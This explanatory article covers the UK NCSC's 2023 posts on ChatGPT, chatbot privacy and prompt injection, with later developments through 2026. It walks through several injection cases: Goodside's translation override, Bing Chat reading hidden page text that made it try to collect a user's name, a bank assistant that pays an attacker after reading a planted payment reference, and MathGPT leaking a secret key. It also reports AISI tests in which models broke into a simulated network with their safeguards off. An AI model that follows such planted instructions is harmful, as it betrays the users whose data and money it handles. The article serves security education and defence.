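# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 posts on ChatGPT, large language models and prompt injection

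## The agency, its three posts and the basic terms

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK government's public adviser on cyber security and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In March and August 2023 it published three short posts about large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The first dealt mainly with the private information that people type into chatbots. In the other two, the NCSC warned about building services on a technology that nobody yet understood well, and about prompt injection, which is text that makes an LLM application act against what its developer or user intended.

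### The agency and its publications

The NCSC began work in October 2016. It says the government formed it from parts of MI5, GCHQ and other bodies to serve as the "National Technical Authority" for cyber security. It advises businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helps organisations recover after a breach. It is not a regulator and cannot force a company to follow its advice.

That advice includes blog posts and formal guidance. The NCSC's *Blog posts* page offers "thoughts, good practice and stories" from the agency and its partners. Each post is signed, and its author may argue in the first person. *AI and cyber security*, formal guidance that the agency issued in February 2024 for managers and board members, has a version number and a review date but no named author.

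In practice, the specialists' views and the agency's formal position overlap. The March 2023 post makes two recommendations in the agency's name. The 2024 guidance repeats whole phrases from the posts, including most of a list of LLM flaws and a definition of prompt injection, and its reading list includes all three posts, labelled as blogs. Within a year, the agency had adopted some of its specialists' early views as its formal position.

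The NCSC had also published *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. LLMs are one kind of machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The principles are for anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with a machine learning component, and they cover the system from the first design decisions to its retirement. The NCSC derived them by "red teaming" a typical project, which means working through it as an attacker would. It said the principles were meant to help people make decisions and were not a checklist or a scheme for grading systems.

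In one of the principles, the NCSC said that complete security against attackers would never be possible, and asked designers to work out what would happen to the whole system if the machine learning part failed. This principle matters a good deal for the later posts. Kate, the agency's technical director for security of AI research, told the interviewer Grant Powell in 2026 that the principles were among the first guidance of their kind in the world. DataGuidance's *UK* notice recorded that the agency published an updated version in May 2024.

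### The three posts

The NCSC's authors sign their posts with a first name and an initial because the agency does not publish surnames, as TechFinitive's *AI chatbots a security risk due to LLMs* explained.

- **14 March 2023:** David C and Paul J, in *ChatGPT and large language models: what's the risk?*, advised readers to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots and considered how LLMs might help criminals.
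- **30 August 2023:** David C, in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, urged organisations to treat LLMs as they would unfinished "beta" software.
- **30 August 2023:** Martin R, in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, described prompt injection and data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from) and argued that established security practice still applies.

David C was the agency's technical director for platforms research, Paul J was its technical director for data science research, and Martin R was a data science researcher. The agency addressed all three posts to cyber security professionals, and the March post also to the public sector and large organisations. Two of the posts refer to the 2022 principles. David C and Paul J recommended the principles to organisations that want to run an LLM on their own machines, and Martin R cited them when discussing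 data poisoning and defences in general.

### Models, prompts and two ways to add information

An LLM is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, most of it from the open internet. Training turns the relationships between words into a set of probabilities. When someone gives the model some text, it calculates which word or piece of a word (a "token") is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A chatbot such as ChatGPT presents this process as a conversation.

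A prompt is the text given to a language model. In most applications, it includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, and any documents the application has added. In a simple translation service, for example, the developer writes a fixed instruction to translate from English into Spanish, and the customer types a sentence to translate. The application joins the two and sends them to the model as a single piece of text.

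A model normally doesn't change after training ends, so an organisation that wants answers about its own affairs has to supply the information. David C and Paul J described two ways to do this. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on additional data. "Prompt augmentation" puts the information into the prompt without changing the model, for instance by pasting in a whole document and asking the model to take it into account.

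Suppose a firm wants a chatbot that answers questions about its staff handbook. It could fine-tune a model on the handbook, which would alter the model for all later answers, but it would have to train the model again when the holiday rules changed. With prompt augmentation, the application finds the page on holidays and adds it to the employee's question. The page affects only that conversation, and the firm can replace the page when the rules change.

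Many applications now automatically fetch web pages, emails or files as they need them, which puts text written by strangers in the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

### Prompt injection and its older namesake

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that outside developers could build on for a fee. Goodside's prompt asked for a sentence to be translated into French, but the sentence was a command to forget about translating and print a boast. GPT-3 printed the boast. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and an instruction to translate it regardless.

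This is direct prompt injection, in which the person using the application types in the text that subverts it. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and argued that the trick was a real security problem because companies were already selling software built in this way. Within days, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot was attacked like this. The bot used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work, and strangers got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

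Goodside made the flaw public, but others had found it earlier. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reports that the firm told OpenAI privately on 3 May 2022, received an acknowledgement within half an hour, and kept the matter confidential until 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) gives the same order of events and credits Jon Cefalu with the first report.

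Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language in which many websites query their databases. A careless developer builds the query by gluing whatever a visitor types into a ready-made command. If a visitor types the name "anna", the database receives this:

```
select * from users where username = 'anna'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name starts and stops. A hostile visitor can type a quotation mark too, which ends the name early, and follow it with a command. In Willison's example the command deletes the whole table of users. Leaving aside a stray quotation mark at the end, the database now receives this:

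```
select * from users where username = ''; drop table users;
```

The visitor was supposed to supply a piece of data, and the database has run it as an instruction. The cure is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the command with a gap:

```
select * from users where username = ?
```

The application passes the visitor's text separately, as the value for the gap. The database treats whatever the visitor types only as a name to look up. If that text is hostile, the database searches for a user with that exact text as a name and finds nobody.

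Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection only where developers use them. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited an SQL injection flaw in file-transfer software from the company Progress, and the security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) gives these figures in its report on an alert from the two US agencies, which again asked developers to use parameterised queries.

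Prompt injection resembles SQL injection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traced many weaknesses of LLM applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, and compared this to the flaw behind SQL injection. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query for prompts, but did not know whether anyone could build one. The August 2023 posts returned to that question.

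### Bing Chat and indirect injection

In February 2023 Microsoft was testing Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, with a limited group. According to a press report preserved in the AI Incident Database, one tester, Kevin Liu, used direct injection to make it print the instructions that its makers had hidden from users. This embarrassed Microsoft but did not harm other users. However, Bing Chat also read web pages, which anyone can write.

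In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that an LLM application will read later, and the person using the application may never see them. In a harmless example, Mark Riedl added a line to an academic profile page, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that Riedl was an expert on time travel. Bing then described Riedl that way to people who asked, as Willison (2023) reported that April in *Prompt injection*.

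The term comes from researchers in Germany. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) set out the idea in *More than you've asked for* on 23 February and tested it on a mock assistant they had built on a GPT-3 model. The assistant could search the web, read the page a user had open and send email, but the researchers had prepared everything these tools returned, and none touched a real system. In one test, a user asked about Albert Einstein, and the assistant fetched an encyclopedia page in which the researchers had hidden a short comment, 34 tokens in a prompt of 1,865. The comment directed the assistant to a second planted text. After reading that text, the assistant answered in a pirate accent.

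This was at most suggestive evidence about commercial products. The model lacked some of the training that newer chatbots had received. In another test, the assistant was meant to coax users into giving their real names, but it often failed to follow the planted instructions until the researchers changed their method.

Researchers then demonstrated indirect prompt injection on Bing Chat itself, and Willison linked to their demonstration on 1 March in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*. Microsoft's Edge browser could show the chatbot in a sidebar, where it could read the open page if the user gave permission. Kai Greshake told Vice that some of the page's content went into the prompt as soon as a conversation in the sidebar began. The researchers put invisible text on a page of their own. When a user opened the page and started chatting, even without asking about the page, Bing Chat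 tried to find out the user's name and then offered a link that would send the name to the attacker.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the same paper, added the Bing Chat results and described several routes for an attack. An attacker can leave text on a website for an application to fetch, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick people into pasting it into a chatbot themselves.

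The NCSC adopted this vocabulary slowly. Two weeks after the Bing Chat demonstration, David C and Paul J mentioned "injection attacks" once, at the end of a list of flaws, without explaining them. In August, Martin R defined prompt injection as an input that "a user" creates to make a model misbehave, which fits the direct kind. The same day, David C imagined a bank customer as the victim of someone else's hidden text, but did not give this case a separate name. NCSC guidance from February 2024 kept most of Martin R's definition but changed "a user" to "an attacker". David C's December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, uses the term "indirect prompt injection" and gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview.

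## Private information in prompts and help for criminals: the March 2023 post

David C and Paul J wrote for readers who worried that ChatGPT might reveal what they typed into it and that it might help criminals. Both of their recommendations concern the first worry. They also made a forecast about crime, but limited it to the near term.

### What happens to a query

In March 2023, a trained model did not automatically learn from the prompts people gave it. A draft contract that a lawyer pasted into ChatGPT would not turn up in a rival's answers the next day. Many people feared that chatbots did learn from every prompt and could repeat one person's secrets to the next person who asked about something similar. David C and Paul J thought there was some cause for concern, but for a different reason.

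The risk lay with the provider, because anyone who types a question into ChatGPT sends it to OpenAI, which can see it and stores it. The authors thought that providers would "almost certainly" use stored queries at some point to develop the service or the model. Partners or contractors might read them, and some of the content might go into a future version. One user's text could therefore reach another user, but only through a new round of training.

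Storing queries is risky even if the provider never trains on them. Hackers could steal them or an insider could leak them, though the NCSC thought the provider was more likely to make them public by accident. It expected the risk to grow as more organisations produced LLMs. A company with different ideas about privacy might also buy the provider and acquire the queries users had entered under the old owner.

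A question can be sensitive even when it contains no confidential data. The post gives the example of a chief executive who asks how best to lay off an employee. A student of employment law could ask the same question harmlessly, but coming from the head of a company, it suggests that somebody there is about to lose a job. Questions about health or relationships can be just as revealing. The post also warns that queries made under one login may together reveal more than any one of them would alone.

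The NCSC therefore recommended that people keep sensitive information out of queries to public LLMs, its term for chatbots such as ChatGPT that are open to anyone. It also recommended against submitting any query that would cause problems if it became public, such as the chief executive's question. Rather than have employers ban chatbots, it asked them to let staff experiment without putting the organisation's data at risk.

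### Cloud-provided and self-hosted models

Some organisations would want to give an LLM sensitive material anyway, for example to automate a business task. David C and Paul J discussed "private" LLMs for these organisations, which could either rent one from a cloud provider or run one on their own machines.

The terms of use and privacy policy matter as much for an LLM from a cloud provider as for a public chatbot, although they are more likely to fit the terms of a cloud service that the organisation already uses. The authors suggested asking whether the vendor's researchers or partners can see the data and in what form, whether the vendor pools it with other customers' data, and when the provider's employees may look at queries.

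Self-hosting keeps the data in-house, but the authors expected it to be "highly expensive". They thought it might be suitable for organisational data after a security assessment. They referred readers to the agency's guidance on securing infrastructure and data supply chains.

The warning about cost is now partly out of date. In November 2026 the NCSC wrote of "cheap, capable open models", which anyone can download and run, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency was explaining how attackers keep their costs down, but a law firm or a hospital can download the same models. OpenAI released a small one in August 2025 that needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a good laptop has. A large model that serves thousands of staff still needs costly hardware and people to maintain it.

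### Exposed chats and unapproved chatbots

On 20 March 2023, six days after the post came out, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced it to a bug in an open-source library and said some users might have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The exposure was accidental, which the authors had thought more likely than an attack.

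Other accidents followed. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that a database containing chat histories from users of the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek was open to the internet without a password. That summer thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. Users had chosen a setting that made shared chats discoverable, perhaps without realising what this meant. OpenAI removed the setting.

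Providers' policies have also confirmed the prediction about development. By late 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, used conversations from consumer accounts for training unless the user opted out. Neither trained on business customers' data by default. ChatGPT had also gained a memory feature that lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations when answering that user. This does not pass the text to strangers, but it is no longer accurate to say simply that the model forgets each query. *Does ChatGPT pose a cyber threat?*, a 2023 commentary on the NCSC's post by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that recent updates might already have changed the position on queries.

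The NCSC returned to the subject on 7 September 2026 with a post on "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use outside their employer's approved systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the agency expected the practice to persist because employees adopt new services faster than organisations can assess them. The agency also warned that consumer services may store what staff enter, or use it to improve the service. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, this may happen unless specific privacy controls are in place, a qualification that the March 2023 post lacked.

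To show how common shadow AI is, the NCSC cited a finding that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. The figure comes from Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. Microsoft also found that 51% used such tools every week and 49% had used consumer AI assistants to draft or answer workplace messages. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,003 employees for the study in October 2025, according to Turner's *Seven In Ten UK Employees Using Unapproved AI Tools, Microsoft Finds*.

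Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it has an interest in the result. The 71% is also the share who had ever used an unapproved tool, whether or not they typed in anything confidential. But answering a work email with a chatbot usually means pasting in the email, so many respondents had probably done what the NCSC advised against in 2023.

The agency's advice to employers had changed little. It told organisations to try to reduce shadow AI, because they could not block every tool, but it did not ask people to stop using AI. It wanted staff to feel able to say which tools they would like to use.

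### The forecast about crime

By March 2023, people had shown that LLMs could help write malware (malicious software). The fear was that someone with bad intentions and little skill could now build tools they couldn't have built before.

David C and Paul J doubted this because LLMs of the time sounded convincing whether or not they were right. An expert can check a model's code and discard what doesn't work, so an LLM saves the expert time on simple tasks, but a beginner cannot tell good code from bad. For complex malware, even an expert would do better writing it from scratch than correcting the model's mistakes. David C and Paul J said this trade-off would change as LLMs improved, and thought that someone able to write highly capable malware could probably coax an LLM into writing it too.

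The NCSC was more concerned about intruders who had already broken into a network. An intruder struggling to find data or gain more powerful access rights could ask an LLM for advice and get an answer resembling a search result with more context. That answer might enable an attack the intruder could not otherwise have carried out, or it might be wrong in a way that got the intruder caught sooner. Either way, the provider would probably keep the attacker's queries, as it keeps everyone else's.

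The authors also expected LLMs to help with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware. LLMs imitate writing styles well and work in many languages, so a technically skilled criminal with poor English could use one to write a convincing English email.

The NCSC expected that, in the near term, phishing emails would improve and attackers would try techniques that were new to them. It saw "a low risk of a lesser-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware". It did not say how long the near term would last.

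### Calming fears or warning of dangers

The post led to opposite headlines in the press. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calms Fears Over ChatGPT Threat* opened with the low risk that ChatGPT would democratise cybercrime "for the masses". TechRadar's *The NCSC warns of the dangers of ChatGPT* reported that the NCSC had exposed risks and that more sophisticated attacks were now more likely.

Both headlines had a basis in the post, but each overstated what it said. David C and Paul J used the words "low risk" only about unskilled people writing highly capable malware, a much narrower claim than one about cybercrime for the masses. Infosecurity Magazine did quote their warning about attackers going beyond their current abilities, and it also reported the privacy advice.

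TechRadar made a more obvious mistake. It said the authors had debunked the idea that chatbots "learn and store" what users enter, and called the idea untrue. The authors had rejected only the idea that chatbots automatically learn from queries. They explicitly said that providers store queries, and most of their advice depends on this. TechRadar's next paragraph says that information about queries goes back to OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the previous paragraph.

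Slaughter and May read the post more carefully. The firm reported the "low risk" of malware from less skilled criminals, but added that this judgement was likely to change as the technology improved.

### The NCSC's later assessments

The agency's intelligence analysts took up the question in January 2024, in the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. They looked two years ahead and used a fixed scale of probability words, on which terms such as "highly likely" stand for set ranges. The March post's "low risk" had no such scale behind it. The analysts estimated how much AI would add to the abilities of different attackers, grading the gain as minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" or significant:

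| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised crime | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, social engineering, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
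| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

This agreed with the March forecast on phishing. The analysts pointed out that AI removes the spelling and translation mistakes that often give a phishing email away. They were less worried than David C and Paul J about AI helping an intruder move through a network, though they expected it to help thieves pick out the most valuable data.

The entry for novices and malware is harder to interpret. In the accompanying text, the analysts wrote that any limited gain in malware development was highly likely to go to attackers who were already capable. They also expected organised groups to pass AI-enabled tools to novices, which may explain the entry, since a beginner can use malware that an expert wrote with an LLM's help.

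In May 2025 the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It now expected the most important development to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had already shrunk to days. Novices would still gain only "from a low base", mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption. The agency thought that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

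By autumn 2026 the NCSC's language was stronger. In October Paul J (a name that also appears on the March 2023 post) and Brad A wrote for the agency that the latest AI was "re-writing what is possible" for attackers and defenders. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported that on 3 November the agency said it was highly likely that by 2028 a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

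The agency still did not expect AI to change the nature of most attacks. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes its chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the risk was rising "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne blamed old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale. The Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) gives the review's view that AI was more likely to scale up existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities. It also gives a reason for caution about that view, because a week earlier governments and companies had worked on urgent updates after AI helped discover two critical flaws in a programming language vital to 70% of the world's websites.

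The review's own figures fit Horne's account. Most successful attacks used known flaws, stolen credentials or social engineering. But the figures stop at 31 August 2026. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which the NCSC published on 24 November, Kris B, Ellen T and David Chismon described a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks.

These attackers use frameworks built around AI agents, which are LLM applications that carry out steps by themselves. Security testers originally designed the frameworks to probe their own side's defences. Martin reported the agency's view that the frameworks work faster than human attackers without such tools, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can spot them easily for now. The frameworks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the agents' individual tools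 gave a typical attacker nothing that was not already available. But it saw "an uplift in capability" from the frameworks as a whole.

In 2023, David C and Paul J considered a different kind of help, asking whether a beginner could get a chatbot to write advanced malware. An attacker with one of these frameworks may not need advanced malware, because the agent can keep trying ordinary methods until it finds a system that someone left unsecured.

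### The AI Security Institute's test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network on which AISI tests whether a model can break in by itself. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation, of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier network, no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find.

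AISI spent five months on the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

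The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and it cautioned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Real defenders might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

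Even so, the result undercuts the NCSC's view in May 2025 that advanced attacks would need skilled people throughout. Nineteen months later, two models carried one out in a simulation without human help. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and told organisations to reassess their risk and expose less to the internet.

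David C and Paul J's forecast was about how much an LLM helps a person with little skill. To measure that, researchers would have to give beginners the same task with and without the model and compare the results. AISI did not measure this, because it tested models alone. Its task was also breaking into a network, which need not involve writing advanced malware.

A beginner who asked a chatbot for malware in 2023 had to judge whether the code worked, and usually couldn't. A model that tests its own ideas and repairs its own tools does much of that judging, so the operator's skill matters less. The main obstacle for a beginner is then getting access to a capable model that will not refuse. In its November post, the NCSC reported that attackers were already using open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones.

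## Prompt injection: the August 2023 warning, its press reports and the search for a cure

The March 2023 post considered criminals who use a chatbot as a tool, while David C's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* considered attacks on other people's LLM applications. Research suggested that an LLM "inherently cannot distinguish" an instruction from the data supplied with it. A model asked to summarise an email may therefore follow instructions the sender wrote in the email instead.

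Neither David C nor Martin R ruled out a cure for prompt injection. David C wrote that it "may simply be an inherent issue" with LLMs, and that some strategies made it more difficult but there were "as yet" no "surefire mitigations". In the companion post, Martin R also wrote that no failsafe measure existed "at present".

### The bank example

David C's first example was a hostile user who coaxed an organisation's chatbot into making upsetting or embarrassing statements, which soon appeared on social media. This posed a small risk to the organisation's reputation. The next example was imaginary and more serious.

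A bank gives its customers an LLM assistant that answers questions about their finances and acts on their instructions. An attacker sends a customer a payment request and hides a prompt injection in the reference field, where a sender would normally write something like "rent for May". Later, the customer asks the assistant, "am I spending more this month?" The assistant reads through the customer's transactions to answer, treats the attacker's reference as an instruction, and sends the customer's money to the attacker's account.

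The attacker manipulates only the model. The customer asks a sensible question and does not click on a link or give away a password. The bank's payment system receives an order from an assistant that is allowed to send such orders, so the order may look normal.

The theft is possible because the assistant has permission to move money. If it could only read the account, the hidden text might still make it give a false answer, but the assistant could not make the transfer. The customer's question required only read access, but the bank had also let the assistant make payments so it could handle other requests, and the attacker used that permission.

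Martin R's definition covers only input from "a user", so it leaves this case out. The definition does fit Martin R's example, MathGPT, an application that turned questions in ordinary language into code to do mathematics. A security researcher realised that MathGPT ran what users typed as code, used this to get into the machine that hosted it, and extracted a secret access key before reporting the flaw. Someone who read only Martin R's post could conclude that an application is safe if its users are trustworthy.

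### The press reports of August 2023

Some reporters missed the same distinction. Satter (2023), in *British officials say AI chatbots could carry cyber risks*, wrote for Reuters that a bank's chatbot might make an unauthorised transaction if a hacker "structured their query just right". This turns an indirect attack into a direct one, because the hacker talks to the chatbot. UKTN's *Cybersecurity agency gives AI chatbot warning* (2023) likewise blamed "rogue users putting in the right prompts". The difference matters because a bank trying to stop rogue users would watch what people type to the assistant and might never look at the references on incoming payment requests.

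TNW's *LLMs prone to data poisoning and prompt injection risks, UK authority warns* (2023) confused the example in another way. It said that criminals could trick a bank's assistant by tampering with the data available to LLMs and using it to conceal a prompt injection. The attack in the NCSC's post does not involve training data, because the payment reference reaches the model in a prompt after training has ended.

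Other outlets kept the hidden reference, including The Record in *UK cyber agency warns of potentially fundamental flaw in AI technology*, Computer Weekly in *NCSC warns over possible AI prompt injection attacks* and Popular Science in *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack*. The Popular Science article also used the term "indirect prompt injection" and described a real demonstration. The security researcher Johann Rehberger asked ChatGPT to summarise a YouTube video whose transcript contained planted instructions. ChatGPT began the summary normally, but when it reached the planted text, it said that the attack had worked and told a joke.

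The Record also followed up David C's remark that developers had already seen attempted attacks. The software company Honeycomb had said people were trying prompt injection on its live product, in some cases to extract customer information. Honeycomb had therefore kept its LLM away from user data and back-end systems. Computer Weekly described the attempts developers had seen as generally silly or harmless, which understates what Honeycomb reported.

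Some quotations in these articles differ from the post now on the NCSC's site. In The Record's version of the bank example, the attacker sends "you" a request and takes "your money", and the customer's question about spending is missing. The current text has "a user" and includes the question. It also says that organisations hopefully "wouldn't fully trust it yet", but The Record and Satter both leave out "yet". Satter wrote before publication, describing posts "due to be published Wednesday", so reporters may have worked from an advance version. The NCSC could also have edited the post soon after publication. Computer Weekly and Popular Science quoted the current wording.

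*Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, an article by the security firm ThreatDown, attributed the comparison to the agency and called prompt injection "not very different" from SQL injection and similar attacks. David C had mentioned SQL injection only as a contrast. People generally understood how to solve that well-known problem, whereas testers of LLM applications might need techniques closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people.

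### The argument against the SQL comparison

By December 2025, David C had noticed that many security professionals compared prompt injection to SQL injection, as ThreatDown had, and he called the comparison "dangerous". *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why.

The argument starts with how a database treats instructions and data. The database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. Because the engine handles the two differently, a developer can keep them apart with a parameterised query. Other old problems have similar cures. Some ARM processors, for instance, tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the separation.

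An LLM has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. When a recruiter's application asks a model to score a CV, the recruiter's instruction and the CV are both earlier text, and either can affect what comes next. An equivalent of the parameterised query would therefore have nothing to separate. David C listed three defences that researchers were pursuing: detecting attempted injections, training models to prioritise instructions, and marking which text is data. In David C's view, all three impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one.

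This reasoning shows that a model lacks the database's guarantee. Attacks need not succeed often, though, because a program that predicts tokens can still learn that a good answer usually ignores commands in a payment reference. Unlike a database, which only has to compare a visitor's text with the names it holds, a model has to interpret an email to summarise it. The email's words must therefore be able to influence the answer, which is a further obstacle to a complete cure.

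David C hedged here too, writing that there was "a good chance" that nobody would ever properly mitigate prompt injection as developers can mitigate SQL injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* went further, reporting that he argued the three defences were "doomed to failure". In fact, the post recommends marking external text as data to make attacks harder. It advises readers to be wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

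David C proposed thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of using the SQL comparison. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and wrongly uses it on that person's behalf. Suppose a web service can write to every file on a server, and a visitor without that permission asks it to save a report over the password file. If the service checks only its own permissions, it will overwrite the file. Checking the visitor's permissions instead prevents this.

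In the bank example, the assistant is the deputy. It has the customer's authority to make payments, and the attacker, who has none, uses that authority through the payment reference. Checking the requester's rights doesn't help if the model treats the attacker's request as the customer's. David C therefore thought that developers could fix an ordinary confused deputy vulnerability but could only reduce the risk from an LLM, partly by using controls outside the model to limit what it is allowed to do.

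The 2023 post said research suggested that prompt injection might be inherent in large language models. The later post gives a reason based on how the models work, and warns that a false analogy with SQL injection can lead developers to rely on a fix that does not exist. David C did think the history of SQL injection was relevant. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults. Companies are now adding generative AI to most applications, and David C feared "a similar wave of breaches".

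### Building the boundary into a model

Researchers have tried to give models the boundary they lack between instructions and data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes earlier tests by Zverev and colleagues in which no model reliably separated the two. Careful prompt wording, automatic prompt optimisation and further training were all insufficient.

ASIDE changes the model's design. Before an LLM processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's email. ASIDE applies a fixed mathematical operation, a rotation, to the embeddings of data, so the same word has a different embedding when it is part of the data. Developers can add ASIDE to an existing model without repeating its main training.

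This partly answers David C, since it shows that a model can predict the next token and still be designed with a distinction between instructions and data. But according to *ASIDE*, the separate embeddings make it "easier" for a model to avoid carrying out an injection, whereas a parameterised query makes the equivalent mistake impossible.

Research from 2026 still describes the problem as unsolved. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026) reports that many LLM applications still have no reliable way to preserve the boundary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes separators, role labels and written warnings as useful, but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". It also discusses future models that could use information from untrusted text without letting that text change their goals or permissions. *Are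 You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026) reports that models still lack such a boundary, and warns that a detector may recognise an injection in the input without showing whether the injection controls the answer.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, as David C did not, that researchers have yet to agree on what separating instructions from data should mean. Under a common interpretation, a model should ignore every instruction in text marked as data, but it then couldn't help an employee who reasonably asks it to read a colleague's email and do what it asks. For that task, the model has to identify the instructions in the email and decide which to follow. The paper calls the separation a key research problem and adds the words "if attainable".

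### How often attacks succeeded in 2026

Developers now publish figures for how often injections work. These vary greatly with the attacker and the task, as tests in Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 show.

One of these tests was a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK's AISI, its US counterpart and model developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacker's aims include stealing private data and causing unintended financial transactions, the harm in the NCSC's bank example. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. In scenarios where the model used software tools, as a bank's assistant would, the success rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. The best model from another company, Gemini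 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

These attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give "a false sense of security". It also reported tests with attacks that Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, had learned by practising on the test scenarios. For browser use, Anthropic used attacks developed against an older Claude model. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

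| Task for Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

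The safeguards in the first three rows are programs that inspect incoming material for injections before the model acts on it. The browser test added a second program that blocks dangerous actions.

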